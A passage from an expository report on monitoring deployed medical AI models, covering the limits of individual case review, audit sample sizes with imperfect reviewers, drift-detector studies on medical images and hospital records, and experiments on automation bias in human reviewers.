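Doctors also often know why practice has changed. Finlayson and colleagues want them to ask frequently whether their own practice is unusual or has recently changed.

Another advantage is speed, because an expert can judge a case without waiting for the outcome. This works best when the right answer is already a fact, such as whether a bone is fractured. If the model predicts a 30% risk, the expert can only offer another prediction, and the patient's recovery would not prove the 30% wrong.

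### What one case can reveal

A reviewer who looks at one case is in the position of a statistical test with a sample of one. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) notes that such tests are suitable for finding anomalies but poorly suited to finding shifts. An inequality in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper on software for recognizing AI-written text, explains why. Call the distance between the old and new distributions δ, defined as the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. Then for every possible rule,

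P(signal on a new case) − P(signal on an old case) ≤ δ

and reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² cases. For a reviewer, the distributions cover everything she can see, including U.

In label shift, δ is no larger than the change in how common the outcome is. In the invented example, flu season raises the share of patients who need intensive care from 6% to 12%, so a doctor can find winter patients suspicious at most six percentage points more often than summer patients, whatever she looks at. Detecting the change takes roughly 280 cases. The hospital admits that many in a day, but a doctor who sees 50 scored patients a month would need more than five months. She probably knows that it is flu season, but she would not have learned that from any single case.

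Some covariate shifts are visible in a single case, and others are not. If the share of patients over 70 rises from 20% to 40%, each older patient still looks ordinary. If a new scanner produces images with a contrast that no old image had, δ is close to 1, and a radiologist who knows the old images can detect the change from one new image. She still can't tell from that image whether the model has become less accurate. When newer mammography machines raised the recall rate of Google's model, any single needless recall would have looked like earlier ones.

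Whether a reviewer can detect concept drift depends on U. If the change affects nothing that she sees or knows, the proof about drift detectors also applies to her verdicts. For example, a doctor who has not heard how well the new drug works will remember similar patients who deteriorated, and will agree with the model's outdated flags. A colleague who knows about the drug can see immediately that the score is too high.

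Both doctors eventually learn from the outcomes. In the invented hospital, the share of flagged patients who need intensive care falls from 56% to 28%. A doctor with 20 flagged patients a month would see five or six go to intensive care instead of eleven. Any single patient is weak evidence of the change, since 44% of flagged patients avoided intensive care before the drug.

Data errors are often the easiest change to detect from a single case, because the model's input contradicts the patient. A glucose reading of 5.5 mg/dL is not believable in someone who is sitting up and talking. A doctor who has examined the patient may also notice laboratory results that belong to somebody else. A remote reviewer who has only the record given to the model cannot compare it with the patient, so a plausible wrong value will distort the reviewer's judgment as well as the model's output.

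Subgroup failure means that the model performs much worse for one group of patients than for the rest. Suppose 200 patients a month have a certain condition, and the model's error rate for them rises from 5% to 20%, which makes 40 errors instead of 10. The hospital's total rises only from 500 to 530, which is within its normal variation, and each error looks like any other. If 40 doctors share these patients, each sees about one such error a month, but if a specialist clinic treats all 200, its staff see four times as many errors as they would expect.

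### Remembering the error rate

A reviewer can't tell that errors have become more common without knowing how common they were before. If the error rate rises from 5% to 8%, a single error is only 1.6 times as likely as before. A doctor who thought there was a 5% chance that the model had deteriorated this much should raise that estimate to about 8% after seeing one error.

People handle such weak evidence badly. In *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025), 240 students watched a computer draw red and blue balls and estimated the probability that it had switched from a mostly red bin to a mostly blue one. The students knew how often switches happened and how informative each ball was. They overreacted when the balls were weak evidence and switches were rare, and underreacted when the balls were strong evidence and switches were common. Their estimates improved only modestly over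 twenty rounds with feedback. Doctors on a hospital ward face similarly weak evidence and rare changes, though nobody tells them the rates. They may therefore suspect a fault too readily after a few bad scores.

Some contrary evidence comes from *Accurate step-hold tracking of smoothly varying periodic and aperiodic probability* (Ricci and Gallistel, 2017), which reports that people who observe many outcomes in sequence can estimate the underlying rate, although they revise their estimate in occasional steps. But a doctor with 50 scored patients a month sees few errors. She would see four or more in 57% of months at the higher error rate, and in 24% of months when the rate has not changed.

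### How many cases an audit needs

An audit sample replaces this memory with a count. The usual formula for its size, which also underlies *artbin*, a program for planning clinical trials, is

N = ((1.645 × σ₀ + 0.842 × σ₁) / (p₁ − p₀))²

where p₀ and p₁ are the old and new error rates and each σ is √(p(1 − p)). The constants correspond to a one-sided test at the 5% level and a power of 80%. For a rise from 5% to 8%, N is 383.

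This assumes that the expert is always right. Researchers who use large language models to grade other models' answers have studied the effect of an imperfect judge, and the relation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies equally to human reviewers:

apparent error rate = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Here θ is the true error rate, s is the share of errors the reviewer finds, and f is the share of correct outputs she wrongly faults. If s is 70% and f is 2%, the measured change in the error rate is 0.68 times the true change, so the three-point rise looks like a rise of about two points. The table compares the two experts, assuming the hospital audits 200 cases a month, starting when the error rate rises.

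| | Expert always right | Expert with s = 70%, f = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent error rate before the rise | 5% | 5.4% |
| Apparent error rate after the rise | 8% | 7.44% |
| Audited cases needed | 383 | about 845 |
| Time needed | just under 2 months | just over 4 months |
| Additional wrong answers by then | about 575 | about 1,270 |

Solving the relation for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

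θ = (apparent error rate − f) / (s − f)

This correction removes the bias but does not reduce the number of cases needed, because it magnifies chance variation along with the real change. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the margin of error must also include the uncertainty about s and f. With 845 audited cases and a true error rate of 8%, the corrected estimate has a margin of about ±2.6 percentage points if the hospital knows s and f exactly. The margin is about ±4.7 points if the hospital estimated them by testing the expert on 100 known errors and 100 known correct outputs. Most of the added uncertainty comes from f, which applies to the great majority of cases.

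According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction also becomes unstable when s is not much larger than f, and reusing a judge's measured accuracy on another model requires assuming that the judge behaves the same way there. The same problem arises when a model drifts, because its new errors may be harder to spot. If the expert's success rate falls from 70% to about 45% as the true error rate rises to 8%, the audit will still show 5.4%.

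A very low error count is poor evidence that a model is working. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automated judge that recognized only about a fifth of the known fault patterns in AI agents that carry out transactions. It concludes that when such a judge reports no errors, the true error rate is unknown until people check independently. Similarly, if a hospital's doctors almost never override a model, the hospital still does not know how often the model is wrong.

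### Rare faults

Random audits are least effective at detecting rare faults. If a fault affects 0.5% of cases, the probability that an audit of 383 cases includes none of them is 0.995³⁸³, or about 15%. On average, the audit includes two affected cases, along with about 19 ordinary errors. Even if the fault makes every affected output wrong, the overall error rate rises only to about 5.5%. By the formula above, detecting this increase reliably would take more than 13,000 audited cases, and the invented hospital has only 10,000 cases a month.

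Reviewers who check every case see all 50 faulty ones each month. An auditor who already suspects where the errors come from can do nearly as well with little work. If the 50 cases make up one small clinic's entire caseload, a sample of ten from that clinic would contain ten wrong outputs.

But a reviewer who sees a wrong output may not recognize that it is wrong. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a model rarely errs, and may check an output less carefully when it confirms what they already suspect. Experiments on how many errors reviewers catch have produced widely varying results.

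A doctor who recognizes an error may also have reasons to leave it uncorrected. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who sees a harmless thyroid cyst where the AI tool reports likely cancer. If she overrules the tool, she has to document and justify not doing a biopsy, and she may be liable if the tool is right.

### From a corrected case to a report

Even a reviewer who corrects a model's output may not tell anyone about the error. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) describes 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of them chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. The nurses ran into 166 problems, such as missing supplies or wrong information. For 93% of these, they did only what was needed to continue caring for the patient. One nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another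 unit, leaving that unit with less. Only 7% of responses drew anyone's attention to the problem. Most of the nurses interviewed felt gratified when they worked around an obstacle, and they had little time to do more.

None of these problems involved AI, but the 7% is useful for a rough calculation. Suppose the invented hospital's reviewers catch 70% of wrong outputs and report 7% of those they catch. The 50 faulty cases would produce two or three reports a month, with a 92% chance of at least one. The 500 ordinary errors would produce about 25 more, so someone would have to notice that two or three of the reports have a common cause. The 92% figure holds only if each case has an independent chance of being reported. If one doctor handles all 50 and has become used to working around them, there may be no reports.

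Some of the 16 interviewees in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) said that colleagues had no incentive to record the AI's errors and that doing so added work. One pointed out that even a button for agreeing or disagreeing with the output gives biased figures, because some users never click it and others click mainly when the AI is wrong. Another said that nobody had defined an "AI adverse event", so it was unclear what to report to the vendor. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that covariate shift and concept drift fit poorly into the American regulator's category of "malfunction", which makes it harder still to know what to report.

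Feedback may help keep users reporting. One of Chow and colleagues' interviewees found that users kept reporting as long as they regularly heard what had come of their reports, and otherwise went back to their routine. Finlayson and colleagues likewise recommend telling clinicians that someone has noted their concern and, where appropriate, acted on it.

### Mistakes that reviewer and model share

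Review catches fewer errors when the reviewer and the model have difficulty with the same cases. Suppose the model and a doctor working alone would each be wrong on 500 of the 10,000 monthly cases. Both would be wrong on about 25 cases if her mistakes were unrelated to the model's, but the number might be 300 if the same images led both to make mistakes.

The only possible answers are that a patient will need intensive care or won't, so when the doctor and the model are both wrong, they agree, and nobody would notice those 300 cases. If this doctor audited all 10,000 cases, she would disagree with the model on 400 of them, but she would be the one who was wrong on 200 of those. She would measure an error rate of 4%, close to the true 5%, even though she had missed 60% of the model's errors and half of the errors she reported were not errors.

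Agarwal and colleagues found this kind of dependence. Among patients whom the specialists judged not to have a disease, radiologists working without AI still tended to give higher probabilities where the AI did, as expected given that both used the same X-rays. When the radiologists did see the AI's prediction, they gave it too little weight overall, but they also treated it as independent of their own reading. Starting from even odds, two independent readings that each justify a probability of 75% together justify 90%, but if both rest on the same shadow in the image, they justify only 75%.

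A hospital can ask doctors to record their own judgment before they see the model's score, which prevents them from copying its mistakes. This precaution does not help when the same shadow on a scan misleads both the doctor and the model. Finding those errors takes evidence that neither used, such as a biopsy or the patient's later course.

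## Tests of drift detectors on medical data

Researchers have tested drift detectors on retinal photographs, X-rays, mammograms and hospital records to learn how many cases a detector needs and whether its signals are related to the model's accuracy. Most of these tests used old cases with known labels, rearranged or altered to imitate a shift.

### How many images a detector needs

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 retinal photographs from 31,805 patients. They trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. To simulate a shift, they drew one sample from all the images and another from a single group, such as women. They repeated this many times and counted how often each of three detectors signaled a shift.

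The first detector was a classifier two-sample test, in which a neural network learns to tell the new images from the old. The second computed the maximum mean discrepancy using a kernel learned by a neural network. The third applied Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to the grading model's outputs. All three had a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

The classifier test did best overall. The table shows how many training images it needed from each sample, in addition to the 500 from each used for the test itself. The last column gives the grading model's accuracy in deciding whether a patient had disease serious enough for a referral. Its accuracy over all patients was 94%.

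| All new images come from | Training images from each sample | Detection rate | Grading model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 100 | 100% | 95% |
| Asian patients | 500 | 100% | 95% |
| Patients of African descent | 500 | 100% | 91% |
| Patients with another disease, such as glaucoma | 500 | 100% | 90% |
| Photographs of merely adequate quality | 500 | 100% | 92% |
| Latin American patients | 2,000 | nearly 100% | 94% |
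| Women | 30,000 | 79% | 94% |

The hypothetical hospital would collect 1,000 new images in three days but would need three months to collect 30,000. Koch and colleagues suggest that the shift to women was so hard to detect because even experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. The overlap between the samples mattered less. Since 60% of the original images also came from women, a classifier that recognized every patient's sex would correctly identify which sample an image came from only 70% of the time, but on a test of this size that would still be a very strong signal. The main difficulty was learning to recognize sex. With 1,000 training images, the test signaled a shift about as often as it would have if there had been none.

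Hospitals record each patient's sex, so a simple count would show such a change within a day. The image-based test is useful for attributes that nobody records.

The number of images needed to detect a shift had little to do with how harmful the shift was. The shift to white patients was among the easiest to detect, although the model's accuracy was slightly higher for them than for everyone else. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with referable disease that it identified, was lower for them, at 54% against 66% overall. For patients with another disease, accuracy was lower and sensitivity was much higher. Whether these shifts were harmful therefore depends on the chosen measure. The shift to women left accuracy unchanged, so missing it would have done little harm.

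A detector may also raise no alarm because it is too weak to detect the shift. With 1,000 training images, the classifier test detected the shift to lower-quality photographs 47% of the time from 50 new images, 81% from 100 and 96% from 200. When Koch and colleagues replaced its network with a much shallower one, the test detected the same shift only 18% of the time, even from 500 images.

Detectors need larger samples to find smaller changes in the mix of patients. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, compared two sets of 4,000 chest X-rays and replaced part of the second set with X-rays from one group. Their most sensitive detector signaled when they replaced 5% with X-rays of patients aged 18 to 35, which raised that group's share from 6% to about 11%. For patients over 65, they had to replace 30%,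 which raised the share from 62% to about 73%. For men, they had to replace 40%, and with sets of 500 the detector did not signal at any level they tried.

### Which monitor catches which shift

A detector's power also depends on what it compares. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues tested detectors on chest X-rays from Spain, mammograms from the United States and retinal photographs from three countries. One detector compared the diagnostic model's outputs. Another compared features, the numbers a neural network uses to summarize an image. The best features came from a network trained without labels on everyday photographs.

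The output monitor was better at detecting label shift, such as an increase in pneumonia from 4% to 20% of patients, while the feature monitor was better at detecting covariate shift, such as a different mix of scanners. With 1,000 chest X-rays, the feature monitor detected every change in scanners and every fall in the share of women from 51% to 25%, but only 65% of the label shifts. A monitor that combined the two detected nearly all of them. Kore and colleagues' result for men was different, even though both teams used chest X-rays and the same kind of statistical test, which suggests that detection depends heavily on the choice of features.

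Roschewitz and colleagues then tried to identify the type of shift without new labels:

1. Compare the old and new images by outputs and by features. If neither differs, stop.
2. Estimate from the model's outputs how common the disease now is.
3. Resample the old, labeled images so that the disease is equally common among them.
4. Compare the features again. If the difference has disappeared, the change was a label shift. If it remains, there is a covariate shift.
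5. If there is a covariate shift, compare the outputs again. If their difference has disappeared, a label shift occurred as well.

With 500 new images, this procedure correctly identified 91% of label shifts and 87% of covariate shifts. It identified 75% of the cases in which both the mix of male and female patients and the frequency of the disease had changed.

The distinction matters because the wrong remedy can do harm. If a hospital mistakes the higher scores from a newer mammography machine for an increase in cancer and adjusts all risk estimates upward, it makes the estimates worse. If cancer really has become more common, adapting the new images to look like the old ones leaves the estimates too low.

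After detecting a difference, the procedure can only classify it as "label shift", "covariate shift" or "both", even if concept drift has occurred as well. It does not measure whether the model has become less accurate.

### X-rays and hospital records during COVID-19

Kore and colleagues also studied a real change. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken from 2016 to 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, and a model that scored each one for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. Software extracted the labels from the radiologists' written reports. The detector repeatedly compared 500 X-rays with 500 earlier ones, using features and outputs together. The team tracked the model's performance by its AUROC, averaged over the findings. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with a finding than to a random one without it.

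The detector signaled drift after COVID-19 arrived in the spring of 2020 and again after the first wave ended, both times with a delay. The average AUROC stayed flat. The team did not correct for repeated testing, so a few chance signals over the whole period would not be surprising, but chance is unlikely to explain two signals that followed the course of the wave.

Accuracy tracking arguably missed a danger, because the 14 findings date from before the pandemic and do not include COVID-19. The AUROC therefore could not fall just because the model failed to recognize the new disease. An average can also hide losses. When Kore and colleagues varied the share of patients from each of two hospitals, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, but the scores for some individual findings changed more. The software that extracts labels from the reports may also make more mistakes when the patients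 or the reports change.

Even with expert labels, an audit can give a misleading error rate if its sample no longer resembles the patients. Suppose a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month, and its model is wrong for 5% of men and 20% of women. The audit shows an error rate of 6.5%. If women later make up 90% of patients, the true error rate is 18.5%, but an audit with the old quotas still shows 6.5%. Drift detection could alert the auditors to the change.

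On the other reading, the detector flagged a change that did no measured harm. COVID-19 typically appears on an X-ray as hazy or dense patches in both lungs. The model already detected such patches, so it may have been as accurate for the new patients as for the old ones. Radiologists could see the change, and everyone at the hospital knew about the pandemic before the detector signaled. If the labels were right, the hospital had no reason to change the model.

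The flat AUROC supports the second reading, but only for the model's ability to rank patients on these 14 findings. It does not show whether the model's probabilities were still accurate or whether a doctor relying on the model would have missed COVID-19. Kore and colleagues want a drift signal to prompt a new evaluation, which seems right under either reading. An expert check of a few hundred X-rays from the first wave would have done much to settle the question.

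The evidence of harm is stronger in a study of hospital records, where the label was whether the patient died. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto-area hospitals. Two of the hospitals belong to the group that supplied Kore and colleagues' X-rays. The model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, and the detector compared the distributions of the model's outputs.

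It found shifts between age groups, between patients admitted from different places, and between academic and community hospitals. It also found shifts at one hospital when the number of BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) changed. It found none between men and women, and none when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test (for heart damage). It found no shift for the pandemic as a whole, but a two-week moving window showed one in April 2020.

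The shifts the detector found coincided with lower performance, often in particular groups. After the change in BNP testing, for example, the AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system and by 0.12 for those with respiratory diseases. Results were less clear when the team moved a model from community to academic hospitals. For patients under 65, the AUROC rose by 0.07, but a measure that gives more weight to the precision of the model's warnings fell by 0.26.

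Subasri and colleagues also retrained the model whenever the detector signaled drift, and report that during the pandemic this raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model unchanged. Because an AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, and random guessing scores 0.5. Performance that poor is hard to reconcile with the detector finding no overall shift for the pandemic. Retraining may well have helped, but probably by less than 0.44.

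### An alarm without any change in the outputs

Nobody could be certain whether the shift in the pandemic X-rays had done harm. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) removed this uncertainty in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* by constructing a change that could not do harm.

They used two public models that look for diseases on chest X-rays. Each model first turns an image into a list of 1,024 numbers, h, called its representation. Its last layer then computes the outputs as

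z = Wh + b

where W is a table of fixed weights and b a list of constants. Because there are many more internal numbers than outputs, some changes in h cancel out. If an output is the sum of two internal numbers, for example, adding 3 to one and subtracting 3 from the other leaves it unchanged. In general, any displacement δ for which Wδ = 0 has no effect, since W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b. In these models, 1,013 of the 1,024 independent directions leave all 18 outputs as they were.

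Badea and colleagues added such a displacement to the representation of every image, using three sizes for each model. One monitor compressed the representation to 64 numbers and applied a maximum mean discrepancy test to them. The other applied the same test to five of the outputs. The representation monitor signaled drift all six times, and the output monitor never did. The outputs and the Brier score changed only by rounding error. The Brier score measures performance as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual answer (1 for disease, 0 for none).

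On the monitor's scale, the displacements were comparable to the effects of visible changes such as blur. However, the representation monitor also missed some displacements, and it never signaled in six attempts when the team chose one that disappeared in the compression to 64 numbers.

Badea and colleagues then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, using ten kinds of alteration, such as brightness, blur, noise and rotation, at three strengths each. Across both models, the representation monitor signaled drift in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, each monitor signaled drift in one or two of 30 tests per model, close to the intended false-alarm rate of 5%.

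The first monitor did best on these alarm rates. The team also used the size of each monitor's signal to predict how much the Brier score would worsen. They fitted the prediction to one model and nine kinds of alteration, then applied it to the other model and the tenth kind. Predictions from the representation were no better than always guessing the average worsening. The change in the model's mean predicted probabilities gave the best predictions, with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for guessing the average.

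The order was reversed when the exercise was repeated for losses in AUROC. Compared with the guess, the representation monitor's error was 43% lower and the error from the mean probabilities was 63% higher. This second comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that a hospital should decide which kind of loss it wants to detect before it chooses a monitor. Calibration improved in 22 of the 60 combinations of model and alteration.

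Badea and colleagues had set a minimum average AUROC of 0.75 in advance, but both models fell short, scoring 0.733 and 0.714 on the unaltered images. The team had no plan for this outcome. They kept both models, disclosed the decision and limited their claims. The finding that the six displacements have no effect remains convincing because it follows from algebra, whatever the model's quality. The predictions of harm are less certain because a better model might lose accuracy in a different pattern.

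In an exploratory repeat with two other models, which scored 0.765 and 0.772, displacements without effect again triggered the representation monitor six times out of six and never triggered the output monitor. The team also made small changes to the representation that raised all five outputs by a fixed amount. The four larger changes worsened the Brier score and triggered the output monitor each time, but they never triggered the representation monitor.

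Badea and colleagues conclude that staff should respond to an alarm from the representation by checking scanner settings, image processing and the source of the data. They advise against withdrawing the model unless its outputs, later labels or a rule agreed in advance support doing so.

### Radio signals: monitoring the error directly

A test outside medicine shows how much detecting change can differ from detecting harm. Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, monitored a model that estimates how the air, buildings and movement distort a phone's signal on its way to a base station. The phone's transmission includes pilots, short pieces that the base station knows in advance. The monitor hides a quarter of the pilots from the model, has it estimate the distortion there from the rest, and compares the estimate with the signal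 that arrived. After a correction for noise, this gives the model's error without outside labels.

The team simulated ten environments at 13 noise levels. They called a shift harmful if the model's squared error was at least 1.5 times as large as in a familiar environment with the same noise, and benign if it was at most 1.2 times as large. They set every monitor to a false-alarm rate of 5% in the familiar environment.

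| What the monitor tracks | Alarms during harmful shifts | Alarms during benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 38% | 31% |
| The model's internal activity | 58% | 34% |
| Estimated error | 82% | 9% |

The input monitor was hardly more likely to signal during a harmful shift than during a benign one. Averaging over five times as much data improved the error monitor's alarm rates to 96% during harmful shifts and 8% during benign ones. But it also raised the alarm rates during benign shifts to 53% for the input monitor and 60% for the internal activity monitor, because more data makes harmless differences easier to detect too.

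Most medical models have no equivalent of the pilot signals, because an X-ray does not include part of the correct diagnosis to check the model against. The estimated error can also be the wrong quantity to rely on. Darabi and colleagues used it to decide when to switch between the model and a conventional method. In one series of changing environments, 33–39% of data blocks failed to arrive correctly, compared with 16–17% for the conventional method alone.

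### What simulated shifts leave out

Researchers learn little about concept drift by resampling old images, because each image keeps its old label. The mix of patients changes, but resampling introduces no new treatment, disease or diagnostic rule. Altered images have the same limitation. If a team blurs an X-ray and keeps the original diagnosis, it can measure how blur affects the model's performance, but not the effect of a change in what doctors count as pneumonia.

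The changes in these tests are also simpler than real ones. Koch and colleagues replaced the whole patient population with one group, whereas a hospital's population usually changes only in part and over months. They found that weaker versions of a shift were harder to detect, and they caution that image quality is only one of many things that can change in how images are taken. Badea and colleagues likewise say that their alterations do not reproduce natural differences between hospitals, devices or patients. A new scanner may arrive with new staff and a new referral policy, and the effects may add up or cancel out.

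A hospital can't learn from simulations how often harmful shifts occur, and without that figure it can't work out how many alarms will deserve attention. Suppose one week in twenty has a harmful shift and the rest have benign ones. At the alarm rates in the radio test, harmful shifts would account for 32% of the error monitor's alarms but only 6% of the input monitor's. If harmful shifts were ten times rarer, those shares would fall to about 4% and 0.6%.

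The delay before a signal is similarly hard to transfer from simulations to hospitals. In a simulation, the researcher knows the first day of the shift and can count the cases until the detector signals, but a change in a hospital's referrals or coding may have no clear first day. The arrival of COVID-19 is unusually well dated, but it was also much larger and better known than most changes that a monitor is supposed to find. Koch and colleagues recommend that manufacturers also test the detectors before live use on past data from a deployed system known to have gone through real shifts.

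## Experiments on people reviewing a model's output

Researchers test human reviewers by showing them cases together with a model's outputs, some of which are wrong, and comparing the reviewers' answers with the correct ones. A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a correct one. The rates of both failures matter, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but also reject every correct output.

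### Cases unlike the training data

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether people rely on a model less where it is less accurate. In two of the three tasks, participants read seven facts about an American defendant, such as age and earlier arrests. In one of these, they predicted whether the defendant would violate the terms of release before trial, and in the other, whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. In the third task, they read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from a list of five.

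The team trained each model only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, or on biographies of at least 281 characters, and used younger defendants and shorter biographies as unfamiliar cases. Each task had 1,296 participants from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Half of the participants saw the model's prediction with every case and half did not. The table compares the model with people who had no help.

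| Task | Model, familiar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases | People alone, familiar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating terms of release | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| New crime within two years | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

The experiment gives little reason to think that people noticed where the model was worse. In the tasks about defendants, where guessing gives 50%, people agreed with the model about ten percentage points less often on unfamiliar cases. In the task about terms of release, they also agreed with fewer of its wrong predictions. But the same differences appeared among participants who never saw a prediction and so can't have been responding to the model. Their own judgments resembled the model's less when the defendant was young. In the task about new crimes, the fall in agreement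 was not significant in two of the three groups that did see the predictions.

In the profession task, people agreed with the model slightly more often on the short biographies, although the model was less accurate there and people working alone were more accurate. Liu and colleagues suggest that the short texts left participants less confident in their own judgment. The extra agreement was mostly with correct predictions, so it did no obvious harm, but it is not evidence that people had become more cautious.

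In all three tasks, the answers of participants who saw the model's predictions generally matched more of its wrong ones than the answers of participants who worked alone. This comparison directly measures automation bias because it accounts for the mistakes people would have shared with the model anyway. On familiar cases, people with the model's help were less accurate than the model alone. On unfamiliar cases in the tasks about defendants, they were about as accurate as the model, partly because its accuracy had fallen to little better than guessing.

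### Errors that a reviewer can find

Nobody can tell from seven facts about a defendant whether that person will commit another crime. Reviewers have a fairer chance of catching a wrong output when the evidence they are given shows that it is wrong.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people, also recruited online, to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had chosen the figures, so they controlled which ones were wrong. Each participant checked ten tables, and the team scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

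Participants caught 82% of the figures with mistakes such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of those that broke the rules about what to count, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Participants also rejected correct figures. One was correct only under a particular method of accounting for purchased electricity, and 79% of participants rejected it.

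Participants judged about two-thirds of the seven figures correctly. If each kind of error appeared once among the seven, they accepted about a third of the wrong figures and rejected about a third of the right ones. Without the electricity figure, the share of right figures they rejected falls to roughly 10%.

Rejecting even 10% of right outputs would be a serious problem in a hospital, where wrong outputs are much less common. The invented hospital's model makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases. Reviewers who caught two-thirds of them and rejected right outputs at that rate would correct about 335 errors but overrule about 950 right outputs. If overruling an output always meant reversing it, errors would rise from 500 to about 1,115. Doctors should do better on medical cases than crowdworkers do on emissions tables, but a hospital that measures only how many errors its reviewers catch would miss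 the errors they introduce.

Beck and colleagues also had a random half of the participants type the right figure whenever they flagged one as wrong. This small extra step made them accept more wrong figures and reject fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. The endocrinologist must document and justify every skipped biopsy, which is much more work. The team suggests having one person judge the outputs and another correct them, so that flagging an error creates no extra work for the person judging.

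A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes toward AI and automation. Those who were skeptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed like those who viewed AI favorably. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people do, may therefore overlook errors when they evaluate systems themselves.

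People may defer to any answer already on the page, whether it comes from a machine or a colleague. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece that tested whether deference depends on the source. The teachers reviewed a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark. The researchers randomly varied whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient, and whether its label attributed it to a person or to AI. In an example described by the news site Silicon Canals, the work was worth eight points but had received five, and the screen showed everything a teacher needed to work this out.

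Each teacher gave a revised mark, and the team measured how far it was from the right one. After a harsh mark, the remaining gap was 22% larger on average when the original mark was labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's. This figure compares distances from the right mark, not the shares of wrong marks that teachers left unchanged. After a lenient mark, the label made no detectable difference, so the teachers did not simply trust AI more than people. In the harsh case, they credited the AI with more ability and responsibility, which statistically accounts for over half of the effect. But the researchers did not assign these opinions at random, so this explanation is less certain than the effect itself.

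### Clinicians and biased models

A model that has drifted may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. The closest test of how clinicians respond to such mistakes is a randomized trial by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Each description included the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, so the clinicians had a good deal of evidence that could contradict a wrong prediction.

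Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%. With the biased model, they therefore got about 15% fewer diagnoses right than without AI. Because the loss was about four times the gain, a model would do more harm than good if biased predictions made up more than about a fifth of its output. This figure is rough, since clinicians might respond differently to a bias they met less often.

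The trial measured the clinicians' final accuracy but not the share of wrong predictions they accepted, so some may have followed the biased model completely while others ignored it. Professional training and a full set of clinical evidence did not prevent the model from reducing the clinicians' accuracy.

In a hiring experiment, people followed a biased AI even more closely. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants showed little bias when they chose without AI suggestions. When the suggestions were severely biased, participants' choices matched the AI's around 90% of the time. Choosing between applicants usually has no single right answer, so this figure measures agreement with the AI, not missed errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that a warning may reduce such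 imitation.

### Do explanations help reviewers find errors?

Showing reviewers why the model gave its answer might help them recognize bad reasons. Jabbour and colleagues, who note that regulators have called for such explanations, gave 226 of the clinicians explanations based on the X-ray image. With the biased model, these clinicians were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those without explanations (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial found no clear benefit, but it can't rule out a gain that would undo more than half of the harm.

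*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a model's prediction, and finally with an added explanation of the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the explanation, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Looking at the scans again may have contributed to the gains. The averages also combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong, so explanations could have helped with one kind and hurt with the other.

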